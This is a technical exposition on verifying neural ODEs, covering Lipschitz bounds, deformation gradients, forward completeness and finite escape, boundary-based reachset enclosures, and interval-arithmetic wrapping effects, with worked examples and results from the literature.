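"The Lipschitz constant of a neural ODE" can mean the constant of the vector field f or that of the flow map. For ẋ = −5x, the vector field has the constant 5, and the flow map at time 2 has the constant e^(−10), or about 0.00005. The constant of f is a rate per unit of time, while the constant of the flow map is the largest factor by which differences can grow up to a given time. The bounds e^(LT) and e^(mT) give upper limits on this factor, but they use the worst-case rate for the whole interval.

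The deformation gradient F(t, x) = ∂χ_t(x)/∂x allows a more precise calculation. It satisfies a differential equation of its own, which Gruenbacher and colleagues derive by changing the order of differentiation. The derivative of F with respect to time is the derivative of ∂χ_t(x)/∂t with respect to x. Since χ_t(x) is a trajectory, ∂χ_t(x)/∂t equals f(χ_t(x)). The chain rule then gives the variational equation:

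Ḟ = (∂f/∂x) F, with F = I at time 0,

where ∂f/∂x is the Jacobian of f at the current state χ_t(x). A solver therefore has to follow the state and the matrix together. In the 12-dimensional cart-and-pole problem, this means 12 equations for the state and 144 for F.

In the vehicle example, the variational equation is Ḟ = (1 − tanh²(x₁)) F. On the dividing line x₁ = 0, the slope of tanh stays at 1, so F grows to 148 by time 5. A trajectory that starts at x₁ = 1 soon moves to where tanh is almost flat, so F reaches only 1.31 by the same time.

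An enclosure needs a bound on F for every starting state in the initial ball. A number Λ that is at least as large as ‖F(t, x)‖ for all these states is a stretching factor. To see how it gives an enclosure, draw the straight line from the centre c to any other state x in the ball. The line lies entirely inside the ball and is at most δ₀ long, where δ₀ is the initial radius. The flow turns it into a curve from χ_t(c) to χ_t(x), stretching each short piece by at most Λ. The curve is therefore at most Λδ₀ long, and its end points are at most that far apart:

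‖χ_t(x) − χ_t(c)‖ ≤ Λδ₀.

The ball of radius Λδ₀ around χ_t(c) thus contains the whole reachset. For the x₁ coordinate of the vehicle at time 5, the results are as follows:

| Initial interval | Exact reachset | Λ | Enclosure from Λ | Grönwall enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.9, 1.1] | [5.72, 5.98] | 1.40 | [5.71, 6.00] | [−8.99, 20.70] |
| [−0.1, 0.1] | [−3.39, 3.39] | 148.4 | [−14.85, 14.85] | [−14.85, 14.85] |

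The stretching factor is almost exact for the first interval but no better than the Grönwall bound for the second. In the second interval, strong stretching affects each trajectory only while it is near the dividing line, but a single Λ applies the worst case to the entire interval. Splitting the interval would tighten the bounds for the pieces that do not contain 0.

The value of F at the centre can underestimate Λ. In the first interval, it is 1.31 at the centre but 1.40 at the left end. To cover every starting state, Gruenbacher and colleagues compute a matrix of intervals that contain the entries of F over the whole ball, and then bound its norm. The logarithmic norm gives a simpler bound, because ‖F‖ grows at a rate of at most μ(∂f/∂x)‖F‖. This bound needs less computation but is often looser.

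### Which networks qualify

A network is globally Lipschitz if all its layers are. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists the constants of common activation functions. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and tanh both have the constant 1. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, has the constant 1/4, although some earlier papers gave 1. That is also a valid bound, but it overstates the sigmoid's maximum sensitivity by a factor of four. A linear layer Wx + b has the constant ‖W‖, and the offset b has no effect because it cancels when we subtract two outputs.

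A layer that multiplies two unbounded quantities is only locally Lipschitz, because the slope of x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is unbounded. Dot-product attention, the central operation of transformer networks, is also only locally Lipschitz, since it multiplies inputs by each other to decide how much weight each one receives. Luo and colleagues collect several bounds on its Lipschitz constant within a ball of inputs, one of which grows with the square of the inputs' size. A neural ODE with such a layer still has a unique trajectory from each starting state, but bounding how fast trajectories separate requires knowing how large the states can become.

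### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

If one function follows another, their constants multiply. Since tanh and ReLU have the constant 1, a network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_k and these activations satisfies

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_k‖.

The spectral-norm product bound is easy to compute even for large networks, because a simple iteration approximates each norm. For a proof, the approximation must not be below the true norm. In the two-neuron spiral, the bound is √5, which equals the Lipschitz constant.

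The bound assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction in which the previous layer has already stretched most, and this need not be the case. Consider the vector field

f(x) = (0.1 tanh(10x₁), 10 tanh(0.1x₂)).

Suppose the first weight matrix multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the second multiplies x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 10. Both matrices have norm 10, so multiplying their norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 100, but the true constant is 1. The Grönwall bound grows exponentially with the Lipschitz constant, so after one unit of time the growth factor is about 2.7 with the true constant and e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, with the product bound.

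A local bound can be much smaller because activation functions flatten out. The Jacobian of a network is a product of weight matrices alternating with diagonal matrices of activation slopes, and Matzakos bounds each slope over a chosen region instead of replacing it by 1. If every neuron in a tanh layer has an input of at least 3 in absolute value, all slopes are below 0.01, and that layer alone reduces the bound a hundredfold. This again requires the trajectories to stay in the region.

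Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and Luo and colleagues cite a proof that even approximating it is infeasible under a standard assumption of complexity theory. ReLU networks illustrate the difficulty. Each neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0, and the network is linear wherever the pattern of on and off neurons stays the same. The Lipschitz constant is the slope of the steepest linear piece. A network with 100 hidden neurons has about 10³⁰ conceivable patterns, and an algorithm must also determine which of them can occur.

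Several methods lie between the product bound and an exhaustive search. LipSDP describes the activation functions by quadratic inequalities and solves an optimisation problem to get an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, often tighter than the product bound. LipMIP uses integer programming to find the exact constant of a ReLU network for certain norms, which can take a very long time on large networks. Estimates from sampled slopes are faster but can be too low, so they cannot support a deterministic guarantee.

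### When Lipschitz continuity is not enough

The Picard–Lindelöf theorem and the Grönwall bound apply to ReLU networks, but the variational equation needs the Jacobian of f, which does not exist where a ReLU switches on or off. For example, under ẋ = ReLU(x), states to the left of 0 stay where they are, so F is 1, while states to the right move away and F is e^t. The flow map therefore has no derivative at 0. Software that sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0 would compute F = 1 there, even though nearby states to the right separate exponentially. A sound method can instead allow every slope from 0 to 1 at that point, which leads to the correct stretching factor e^t.

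Verification methods make different assumptions about the smoothness of f. For LRT-NG, Gruenbacher and colleagues assume that f is at least twice differentiable, which holds for tanh and sigmoid networks but not for ReLU networks. In their paper on stochastic guarantees, they assume only Lipschitz continuity and forward completeness, but their algorithm also solves the variational equation and so needs derivatives of f. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues use continuously differentiable activations such as tanh and sigmoid inside the ODE, and allow ReLU in the ordinary layers before and after it.

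## Forward completeness

If a vector field is locally Lipschitz, each starting state has exactly one trajectory, but that trajectory may end before the time horizon. An ODE is forward complete if the trajectory from every starting state exists for all later times. Gruenbacher and colleagues assume forward completeness in addition to Lipschitz continuity in their work on stochastic guarantees. Neural ODEs with standard networks are forward complete, but some with networks that multiply signals together are not, and neither are many models that combine a network with physical equations.

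### Escape in finite time

The equation ẋ = x² is the usual example of an ODE that is not forward complete. Its solution is

x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t).

If x₀ is positive, the denominator shrinks to 0 as t approaches 1/x₀, and the state grows without bound. The time 1/x₀ is called the finite escape time. A trajectory that starts at 1 reaches 10 at time 0.9 and 1,000 at time 0.999, and is undefined at time 1. Trajectories that start at 0 or below exist for all t ≥ 0.

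The reachset at time 1 is [1, 9] from the initial set [0.5, 0.9] and [1, 99] from [0.5, 0.99]. From [0.5, 1], no bounded enclosure exists, because the trajectory from 1 has escaped to infinity by time 1 and the others together occupy every state from 1 upwards. The deformation gradient, 1/(1 − x₀t)², is also unbounded over this set. At time 1 it is 100 for x₀ = 0.9 and 10,000 for x₀ = 0.99, and no finite stretching factor covers all of [0.5, 1].

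A simulation can miss the escape. Ten Euler steps of length 0.1 from x₀ = 1 give about 6.1 at time 1, which looks like an ordinary result, although the exact trajectory has no state at that time. The formula can also be misleading, because for x₀ = 2 it gives −2 at time 1, although the trajectory escapes at time 0.5 and does not continue after that.

Escape also changes what a safety claim means. In the logic that *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* uses, a claim that a system is always safe covers only the times at which the solution exists. The claim that ẋ = x² keeps the state at 1 or above until time 2 is therefore true for x₀ = 1, even though the solution exists only before time 1. For a classifier, a condition on the final state would be vacuous if there were no final state. Platzer and Qian (2025), in *Axiomatization of Compact Initial Value Problems*, express existence up to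 time T as a separate property with its own proof.

If a vector field is locally Lipschitz on the whole state space, a trajectory can end only by escaping to infinity. As long as the state stays in a bounded region, the Picard–Lindelöf theorem can repeatedly extend the solution by some fixed minimum length of time. Bachmann and Mironchenko (2026) call this the boundedness-implies-continuation property in *Lyapunov characterization of boundedness of reachability sets for infinite-dimensional systems*. To prove that a trajectory exists up to time T, it is therefore enough to prove that it stays bounded until then.

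### When Lipschitz continuity is enough

If f is globally Lipschitz with constant L, comparing f(x) with f(0) gives

‖f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x‖ + c, with c = ‖f(0)‖.

A vector field that satisfies such an inequality for some L and c has linear growth. Skjetne (2004), in *Set-stability for nonlinear systems*, shows that linear growth rules out escape. The distance from the origin increases at a rate of at most L times itself plus c, so for L > 0

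‖x(t)‖ ≤ (‖x₀‖ + c/L) e^(Lt) − c/L.

The right-hand side may be very large, but it is finite at every time t. No trajectory can therefore escape to infinity in finite time, because it would have to exceed this bound first.

If a state at distance r from the origin moves at speed at most ω(r), it needs at least the integral of 1/ω(r) from r₀ to infinity to escape from distance r₀ to infinity. For ω(r) = r² and r₀ = 1, this integral is 1, which is the escape time found above. For linear growth, it is infinite. Wintner's theorem, which Bachmann and Mironchenko derive in a new way, guarantees forward completeness when the integral is infinite. This condition allows growth only slightly faster than linear, and even ẋ = x^1.01 escapes from x₀ = 1 at time 100.

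Fast growth in speed leads to escape only if the velocity points outwards. For ẋ = −x³, the speed grows faster than linearly with |x|, but every trajectory moves towards 0 and exists for all later times. If we follow the trajectory through 1 backwards in time, it reaches infinity after half a unit of time. Skjetne therefore distinguishes forward completeness from backward completeness.

If f is globally Lipschitz, the system is forward complete, so assuming forward completeness as well adds nothing. Local Lipschitz continuity is not enough, since −x³ and x² are both locally Lipschitz but only ẋ = −x³ is forward complete. Forward completeness does not imply Lipschitz continuity either. No solution of ẋ = 2√|x| goes to infinity in finite time, because 2√|x| is never more than |x| + 1, but 2√|x| is not Lipschitz near 0, and several solutions can start from the same state.

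### Which neural ODEs are forward complete

If a neural ODE's vector field is W₂ tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ with m hidden neurons, the state's speed is at most √m ‖W₂‖ + ‖b₂‖, so by time T it can travel no further than T times this bound. The output of a ReLU network can grow with its input, so the speed may be unbounded, but the network is globally Lipschitz. Its trajectories can therefore grow exponentially, as in ẋ = ReLU(x), but cannot reach infinity in finite time. Trajectories of deeper networks built from linear layers and these activations cannot reach infinity in finite time either.

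Gates are less straightforward. A gate is a signal that multiplies another signal to control how much of it passes through. Consider

ẋ₁ = σ(x₂) x₁ and ẋ₂ = −x₂,

where σ is the sigmoid. Because of the product, the field is only locally Lipschitz. But σ is always below 1, so the speed is at most the distance from the origin, and the system is forward complete. The usual form of dot-product attention also has linear growth, because its output is a weighted average of linear functions of its inputs, with weights that sum to 1. A neural ODE with such an attention layer is therefore forward complete, although the layer is only locally Lipschitz.

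With an unbounded gate, trajectories can escape to infinity in finite time. The field ReLU(x) · x equals x² for positive x, so every trajectory that starts above 0 escapes. Reversing the sign gives −ReLU(x) · x, which is forward complete. Whether trajectories of such networks escape therefore depends on the trained weights, not just the architecture.

Escape is a more realistic concern when a network controls a physical system whose equations contain powers or products of the state. Let

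ẋ = x² − 2 tanh(x),

where x² is the physics and the other term is a controller with one neuron that tries to bring the state back to 0. The two terms cancel at x = 0 and at about x = 1.32. From any starting state below 1.32, the controller succeeds and the state converges to 0. Above 1.32 the physics wins and the state escapes, in less than one unit of time if it starts at 2. A stronger controller would move this threshold without removing it, because any globally Lipschitz controller has linear growth and x² eventually exceeds it.

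This system is not forward complete, so it violates the assumption of Gruenbacher and colleagues. But every trajectory that starts in the initial set [−1, 1] exists for all time, so the verification question is still well defined for that set.

### From single trajectories to a bounded set

An enclosure has to contain infinitely many trajectories. Even if each one stays bounded up to time T, there might be no bound that covers them all. For ẋ = x² with starting states 0.5 ≤ x₀ < 1, every trajectory exists at time 1, but the states at that time have no common bound.

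This happens because the initial set lacks its end point 1, from which the trajectory escapes. A set is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary, as closed balls and boxes do. If f is locally Lipschitz and the system is forward complete, the states reached from a compact set in a bounded time form a bounded set. *A smooth converse Lyapunov theorem for robust stability* (Lin, Sontag and Wang, 1996) is the source of this theorem in control theory and also covers systems with bounded external inputs.

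Without inputs, each starting state has a neighbourhood whose trajectories stay within distance 1 of the trajectory from that state until time T, by the Grönwall bound. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the initial set because it is compact. The reachtube therefore lies within distance 1 of finitely many bounded trajectories, so it is bounded.

This theorem makes a merely local Lipschitz condition useful for verification. Some ball contains the entire reachtube, f has a single Lipschitz constant on that ball, and the bounds on how fast trajectories separate apply throughout. The theorem does not provide the size of the ball, however. Bachmann and Mironchenko describe boundedness of reachable sets as a purely qualitative property, and prove that it is equivalent to a bound of the form

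‖x(t)‖ ≤ a(t) + b(‖x₀‖) + constant,

with a further term if there are inputs. Here a and b are increasing functions that depend on the system, and a verifier still has to find numbers for them.

One way to compute bounds on the state is to find a function V(x) that tends to infinity as ‖x‖ does and increases along trajectories at a rate of at most V(x). Then V(x(t)) ≤ e^t V(x₀), which keeps the state within a computable region. For ẋ = −x³, the function V = 1 + x² works because it never increases along trajectories. Angeli and Sontag (1999) prove in *Forward completeness, unboundedness observability, and their Lyapunov characterizations* that a system is forward complete if and only if a V of this kind exists.

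Energy can be used this way in mechanical systems. The equations of the cart and pole contain the square of the pole's angular speed, so they do not have linear growth. But if the controller's force is bounded, it can add energy only at a rate proportional to the cart's speed, which is at most a constant times the square root of the energy. The energy therefore stays finite over any bounded time, so the state cannot escape to infinity in that time.

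The theorem depends on the state having finitely many coordinates, as it does in a neural ODE. *Forward completeness does not imply bounded reachability sets* (2023) explains that the proof relies on every closed and bounded set being compact, which is false in infinitely many dimensions. The theorem can fail for a system with time delays, where the state includes its values over a stretch of past time.

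### Proving existence up to the horizon

Forward completeness is a stronger assumption than verification needs, because the trajectories from X₀ only have to exist until time T. For example, ẋ = x² is not forward complete, but its trajectories from X₀ = [0.5, 0.9] exist until T = 1. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov assume only this weaker condition in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (2005). Cyranka and colleagues assume even less for their 2018 method. They require only that f is smooth, which guarantees that trajectories exist for a short time.

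Deciding whether solutions exist up to time T is hard in general. Zhang and Yap (2025), in *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem*, present an algorithm for locally Lipschitz vector fields that returns an enclosure as narrow as the user requires, shrinking the initial box if necessary. Their proof that it halts assumes that all trajectories exist up to T. Zhang and Yap call deciding this an open problem and note that some version of it is undecidable.

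Proving that solutions do exist up to a given time is more tractable. Platzer and Qian consider polynomial vector fields with rational coefficients and compact initial sets defined by polynomial inequalities. If all solutions exist up to time T, their procedure eventually finds a formal proof of this. If a solution escapes to infinity before T, no such proof exists and the search may never end.

In practice, tools prove existence one step at a time with an a priori enclosure. Let B be a box, and let f(B) stand for a box that contains the velocity at every state in B. Nedialkov and Jackson (2001), in *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's*, give the following test. If

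X₀ + [0, h] · f(B) ⊆ B,

then the trajectory from every state in X₀ exists for time h and stays in B throughout. The left-hand side contains every point that a state could reach by leaving X₀ with a velocity from f(B) and travelling for at most time h.

The test works because of the repeated substitution used to prove the Picard–Lindelöf theorem. If one guess for the trajectory stays in B, its average velocity lies in f(B), so the next guess also stays in B. The guesses converge to the true solution, which must therefore lie in B too.

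For ẋ = x² with X₀ = [0.5, 0.6] and h = 0.1, the candidate B = [0.5, 0.7] passes the test. Velocities in B range from 0.25 to 0.49, so the state moves right by at most 0.049, and the left-hand side, [0.5, 0.649], lies inside B. The exact reachtube for this step is about [0.5, 0.638]. The speed condition of Cyranka and colleagues ignores direction, so it must also allow for movement to the left and gives at best about [0.459, 0.641].

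A tool also has to find a suitable B. Neher and colleagues describe a method that starts with B = X₀, computes the left-hand side, uses the result as the next B, and stops when a new box lies inside the previous one. In this example, the upper end rises from 0.6 to 0.636, 0.6404 and 0.6410, approaching 0.6411. In exact arithmetic it never reaches this limit, so each new box is larger than the last and the method never stops. Enlarging the box slightly solves the problem, since an upper end of 0.65 passes.

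### Why the steps cannot pass an escape

From the single state x₀ = 1, the trajectory of ẋ = x² exists until time 1, but the test cannot cover this time in one step. If b is the upper end of B, the largest velocity in B is at least b², so the test requires

1 + hb² ≤ b.

This quadratic inequality has a solution only if 1 − 4h ≥ 0, so no box satisfies it when h > 1/4. At h = 1/4, the box [1, 2] satisfies it with equality.

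From any positive state x₀, the longest possible step is 1/(4x₀), a quarter of the time left before escape. Suppose a tool always takes the longest step and then computes the new state exactly. Three quarters of the time remains after one step, nine sixteenths after two, and about 6% after ten. The steps keep shrinking and never reach time 1. No sound test could get past time 1, since passing would prove that a solution exists where there is none.

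Loose enclosures can make the steps shrink much earlier. If the tool keeps the whole box [1, 2] as the initial set for its next step, the longest step is 1/8 and the new upper end is 4. The next step is 1/16 and raises the upper end to 8. The steps add up to 1/2, so the computation cannot get past half the true escape time. Tools avoid this by using the a priori enclosure to compute a tighter set at the end of each step.

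Nedialkov and Jackson point out that the test often forces short steps, even with tight sets. They recommend a version that includes more terms of the solution's Taylor series, which is more efficient for many problems. For ẋ = x² from x₀ = 1, one extra term raises the longest step from 0.25 to about 0.297.

*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* applies the same principle to a more flexible enclosure. For ẋ = x² with starting states z in [1, 1.25], it takes z + z²t as an approximate solution and allows an error of up to ±0.125 until time 0.125. One round of substitution gives an error between about −0.047 and 0.082. Since this lies inside the permitted range, every trajectory exists for the whole step and stays within these limits.

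If the steps shrink towards zero or the enclosure grows without limit, the solution may be escaping to infinity in finite time, or the cause may only be accumulated over-approximation. In the GoTube paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues report that the enclosures of LRT-NG, Flow* and CAPD for a simple car model exploded after about 20 seconds, which they attribute to the wrapping effect. GoTube's enclosure, which holds with a stated probability of 99%, stayed tight beyond 40 seconds.

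## Why the boundary of the initial set can be enough

To enclose a reachset in a ball, a tool must find how far the reachable states can be from the image of the initial ball's centre. In their work on enclosures with a stated probability, Gruenbacher and colleagues look for the farthest state only among trajectories that start on the initial ball's surface. They justify this by Lipschitz continuity and forward completeness. The argument is correct for models of the form ẋ = f(x), but not for every model their 2020 paper allows.

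### The argument step by step

In one dimension, trajectories cannot overtake each other, so for an initial interval, the trajectories from its two endpoints stay outermost and give the exact reachset. In higher dimensions, the states have no such order, so the proof needs more steps.

The flow map χ_t must be defined on the whole initial ball, which it is if every trajectory starting there exists up to time t. It is one-to-one because two trajectories that are in the same state at time t are the same trajectory by uniqueness, so they have the same starting state. It is continuous by the Grönwall bound.

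If a starting state x is in the interior of the ball, some small ball around x also lies inside. The flow can bend and stretch this small ball but can't fold or flatten it, because no two states end up in the same place. Its image therefore still surrounds χ_t(x). This follows from Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem (1912), which says that if a continuous one-to-one map sends an open region of n-dimensional space into n-dimensional space, the image is also open, meaning that every point in the image has a small ball around it that lies inside the image.

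The general theorem is hard to prove, but the proof for a flow is simpler. If x is in the interior of the initial ball, then following any state close enough to χ_t(x) backwards for time t leads to a state close to x, which is also inside the ball. All states near χ_t(x) are therefore reachable, which puts χ_t(x) in the interior of the reachset. The same argument in reverse shows that a state starting on the ball's surface cannot end in the interior of the reachset, so the flow carries the boundary of the ball to the boundary of the reachset.

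An interior state of the reachset is never the farthest from a given point, since some of its neighbours are farther away. The farthest state is therefore on the boundary of the reachset, and its trajectory started on the surface of the initial ball. This holds in any norm, including the weighted norms that define ellipsoids. The largest and smallest values of each coordinate also occur on the boundary, so the boundary alone determines the smallest box around the reachset.

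Gruenbacher and colleagues call the flow map a homeomorphism, which is a continuous one-to-one map whose inverse is also continuous. The argument only requires the map to be a homeomorphism onto its image, which need not be the whole space. Under ẋ = −x³, for example, every state is between −0.71 and 0.71 at time 1, however far out it started. The two assumptions can also be weaker. Zhang (2026) proves in *Covers for Initial Value Problem* that the flow map is a homeomorphism from a box onto its reachset if f is locally Lipschitz and all trajectories from the box exist up to the time in question.

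### From the boundary to a safety proof

The farthest state gives a ball that contains the whole reachset. Trajectories from the boundary alone do not prove safety, because the unsafe set may lie entirely inside the reachset. Under ẋ = tanh(x), for example, the endpoints of [−1, 1] move away from a small unsafe set around 0, but the trajectory from 0 stays in it. A tool therefore has to fill in the interior before it checks for an overlap. Any convex set that contains the image of the boundary also contains the rest of the reachset.

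*Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren et al., 2023) skips this step and checks whether the image of the boundary lies inside the safe set. It requires the safe set to be simply connected, meaning any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it. In two dimensions this excludes rings, but in three dimensions it still allows a hollow ball, because a loop can slide around the cavity. If the initial set is a solid ball that hardly moves, its surface can lie within the safe shell while its centre is in the unsafe cavity. The safe set must therefore have no cavities, which is true of every convex set, including the safe sets in the paper's experiments.

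Cavities do not matter if the enclosure covers all times from 0 to T and the unsafe set U is closed, fixed and disjoint from the initial set. Suppose some trajectories enter U, and the first to do so starts at a point x in the interior of the initial set and enters U at a state q. Shortly after leaving x, this trajectory is still in the initial set. A trajectory that starts from that later state reaches q sooner, which is a contradiction. The first trajectory to enter U therefore starts on the boundary, so checking the boundary over the whole time interval is enough.

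### When the velocity depends on the starting state

In their 2020 paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues write the vector field as f(x, x(0), t, θ), where θ stands for the network's weights. The velocity may therefore depend on where the trajectory started, and this breaks the argument. Let

f = sin(πx(0)) − x(0), with x(0) in [−1, 1].

Each trajectory has constant velocity f, so the state at time 1 is x(0) + f = sin(πx(0)). The end points −1 and 1 both reach 0, as does the centre. Searching only the boundary would therefore give a reachset radius of 0, but the trajectories from −0.5 and 0.5 reach −1 and 1, so the true radius is 1.

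This f is smooth and Lipschitz, and each starting state has only one trajectory, which exists for all time. But two trajectories in the same state can have different velocities, so they can meet and cross, and the flow map is no longer one-to-one.

Gruenbacher and colleagues' equation for the deformation gradient also leaves out the dependence on x(0). In this example it would give F = 1 for every starting state, but the true value at time 1 is π cos(πx(0)), which is about 3.14 at the centre. They may not have intended f to depend on x(0), since the rest of their derivation treats it as a function of the current state and time. In the GoTube paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues write f(x), for which the argument is valid.

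### Initial sets without thickness

An obvious repair is to store the starting state in an extra coordinate y that never changes. The example becomes

ẋ = sin(πy) − y and ẏ = 0,

which is an ordinary vector field in two dimensions with a one-to-one flow map. But x and y have to be equal at the start, so the initial set is the diagonal segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). A segment has no interior in the plane, so every point of it is a boundary point, and the theorem does not single out its ends. At time 1 the segment has become an S-shaped curve. Its ends are at distance 1 from the image of the centre, but the farthest point on it is at about 1.13.

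The same thing happens whenever the initial set has a lower dimension than the state, for example when a controller's internal state always starts at 0. In the vehicle example, the ends of the initial segment were safe but the middle was not. If the initial set were a thin rectangle, its long edges would contain dangerous starting points, and an enclosure of the trajectories from its boundary would reveal the collision.

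The original argument also works when the dynamics depend on time, ẋ = f(x, t), without adding time as an extra coordinate. Two trajectories that are in the same state at the same time have the same past and future, so the flow map from time 0 to time t is one-to-one. Adding time as a coordinate would lead to the same problem as before, since all trajectories start at time 0 and the initial set would be flat in that direction.

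### Layers before and after the ODE

In a general neural ODE, ordinary layers can undo what the flow preserves. Suppose that the states at the end of the ODE block fill the interval [−2, 2], and that the output is

y = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1).

Both ends of the interval give y = 0.23, while the middle gives 1.52. An enclosure based on the boundary alone could contain only 0.23 and miss every other output.

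A linear output layer causes no such error, because a linear function over the reachset always reaches its maximum and minimum at boundary states. If a classifier has only a linear layer after the ODE block, the smallest lead of the correct label over each other label is therefore on the boundary. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that the boundary of an ordinary network's output set comes from the boundary of its input set if no layer is wider than the one before, every weight matrix has full rank, and the activation functions are continuous and strictly monotonic. Tanh and sigmoid qualify, but ReLU does not because it sends all negative numbers to 0. The example above violates the width condition because one state feeds two hidden neurons.

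If the conditions fail, a tool can still use the boundary for part of the computation. It can enclose the output of the layers before the ODE and propagate only the boundary of that enclosure through the ODE. It can then fill in the interior and pass the full set through the remaining layers.

Liang and colleagues also use the idea for networks that are one-to-one only in places. They divided the input square of a small tanh network into 40,000 cells and found 31,473 on which the determinant of the Jacobian is never zero. They could leave out the ones that did not touch the edge of the square, so only 9,071 cells remained to propagate. A nonzero determinant guarantees only that the network is one-to-one near each point, but this is enough to send interior points to interior points, so these cells can be left out.

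### What boundary methods gain and cost

Deterministic tools can apply the same idea by enclosing the trajectories from each face of the initial box. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, so without splitting, this takes 2n computations instead of one. The enclosures can be tighter because each face has zero width in one dimension, and a smaller initial set usually leads to smaller errors.

Sayed and colleagues measured both effects in their work on mixed monotonicity, using CORA's zonotopes and their own interval method. They tested the two-dimensional spiral, which has four faces, and the five-dimensional network with a fixed point, which has ten. Smaller values mean tighter enclosures, and the values for the second system refer to its first two coordinates:

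| Method | System | Whole set | Boundary | Increase in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | spiral | 1.61 | 1.15 | 3.6 times |
| CORA | fixed point | 1.33 | 1.18 | 8.3 times |
| Intervals | spiral | 24.59 | 12.05 | 4.3 times |
| Intervals | fixed point | 2.29 | 2.29 | 8.5 times |

The time rose roughly in proportion to the number of faces, and on the fixed-point system the interval method gained nothing from the extra computation. Sayed and colleagues describe the boundary approach as efficient because the computation it requires grows only linearly with the dimension. The number of faces does grow linearly, but computing the whole set at once was faster in every test.

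Analyzing just the boundary saves time only when the alternative is to split the initial set into many pieces. If an n-dimensional box is split into k pieces along each side, the whole box has kⁿ pieces and its faces have 2n·kⁿ⁻¹ in total. The faces therefore have fewer pieces only if k is greater than 2n, which is 4 in two dimensions and 24 in twelve.

Liang and colleagues' results for the spiral fit this estimate. They used CORA to check that all trajectories from a square of side 1 end in a given rectangle at time 6. Without splitting, the boundary computation took 8.9 times as long as the one for the whole square. With four pieces per side, it took 0.94 times as long and proved the property with 16 pieces, whereas the whole-square method needed 49. Including failed attempts with fewer pieces, the boundary method took 516 seconds, 72% less than the 1,856 seconds for the whole-square method.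 If both had started with the right number of pieces, they would have taken 221 and 671 seconds.

In higher dimensions, the number of pieces per side matters less than whether the property can be proved from the faces without splitting them. For the 12-dimensional cart and pole with a neural ODE controller, a single computation on the whole initial set failed to prove the property up to time 1.1. The boundary method proved it in about 7,400 seconds without splitting any of the 24 faces. Halving every side of the initial set would have produced 4,096 pieces, although splitting only some of the sides might have been enough.

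Using only the boundary also becomes more advantageous as the time horizon grows. Zhang covers the reachset with many small boxes, and the bound on the number of pieces per side grows like e^(mT), where T is the horizon and m is a bound on the logarithmic norm. On a two-dimensional predator–prey model with a horizon of 2, covering the whole set took 0.02 seconds and covering the boundary took 0.05 seconds. With a horizon of 5.5, the whole set took 3.42 seconds and the boundary took 1.21 seconds. The boundary was slower in all of Zhang's three-dimensional tests, taking about three times as long as the whole set on the chaotic Lorenz system with a horizon of 4.

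## Computing an enclosure that is certain to hold

Deterministic tools move a whole set of states forward in short time steps and add a bound on every error. The resulting enclosure is certain to hold, but the added bounds can grow until it is useless. The methods differ mainly in how they slow this growth.

### One step of set propagation

Interval arithmetic extends ordinary arithmetic from numbers to intervals. For example, [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. Each result contains every value the inputs allow. Software also rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up, so rounding errors cannot exclude a reachable state.

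A step of length h starts from a set X that contains all current states. The tool first finds an a priori enclosure B, a rough box that provably contains the trajectories throughout the step. It then expands the state at the end of the step as a Taylor series in time. With one term beyond the starting state, this is

x(h) = x + h f(x) + (h²/2) x″(s),

where x″ is the second derivative of the state with respect to time, and s is an unknown time between 0 and h. (In several dimensions, each coordinate has its own s.) The part x + h f(x) is an Euler step, and the rest is the truncation error. The state at time s lies in B, so a bound on x″ over B also bounds the error. The tool adds this bound to the image of X, encloses the sum in a simple shape and uses that shape as the X of the next step.

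For ẋ = −x with X = [2, 3] and h = 0.1, the box B = [1.7, 3] contains every trajectory during the step. The Euler step multiplies each state by 0.9, which gives [1.8, 2.7]. Since x″ = x, the truncation error h²x″/2 lies in 0.005 · [1.7, 3] = [0.0085, 0.015]. Adding the two intervals gives [1.8085, 2.715], which contains the exact reachset of about [1.8097, 2.7145]. More Taylor terms would make the error smaller.

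The same formula gives a much worse result if the tool evaluates x − 0.1x term by term. The result is then [2, 3] − [0.2, 0.3] = [1.7, 2.8], which is wider than the initial set even though the trajectories move closer together. This is called the dependency problem, and it occurs because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as if they could have different values. After ten such steps, the interval would be 2.6 wide instead of 0.37. Tools reduce the problem by applying the formula only to the centre of X and using the Jacobian to bound how far the other states end up from the centre's image.

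*C^r-Lohner algorithm* (2007) extends the scheme to derivatives of the flow map and again computes a rough enclosure before the Taylor step. The CAPD library uses this method to enclose trajectories and deformation gradients together. *Rigorous numerics for a singular perturbation problem* (2019) uses CAPD for computer-assisted proofs.

### The wrapping effect

Enclosing the set in a new box at every step can make the enclosure far too large, even without truncation errors. Under the rotation ẋ₁ = −x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁, a step of length π/4 turns every state by 45 degrees. Suppose the initial set is an upright square with sides of length 2, centred on the origin. After one step its corners lie on the axes, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of length 2√2. The next step rotates this larger box, including the corners that no trajectory reaches, and the sides of the new enclosing box are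 longer by another factor of √2.

The enclosure's sides are 4 long after two steps, 8 after four and 32 after eight. After eight steps every state has completed a full turn, so the true set is the original square again. The enclosure is 16 times as wide as that square and has 256 times its area.

Shorter steps reduce the truncation error but make this widening worse, so they can increase the total error. A rotation by a small angle θ widens the box by a factor of cos θ + sin θ, or about 1 + θ, and a full turn takes 2π/θ such steps. With sixteen steps per turn, the box becomes 72 times as wide after a full turn. As the steps shrink, the factor for a full turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

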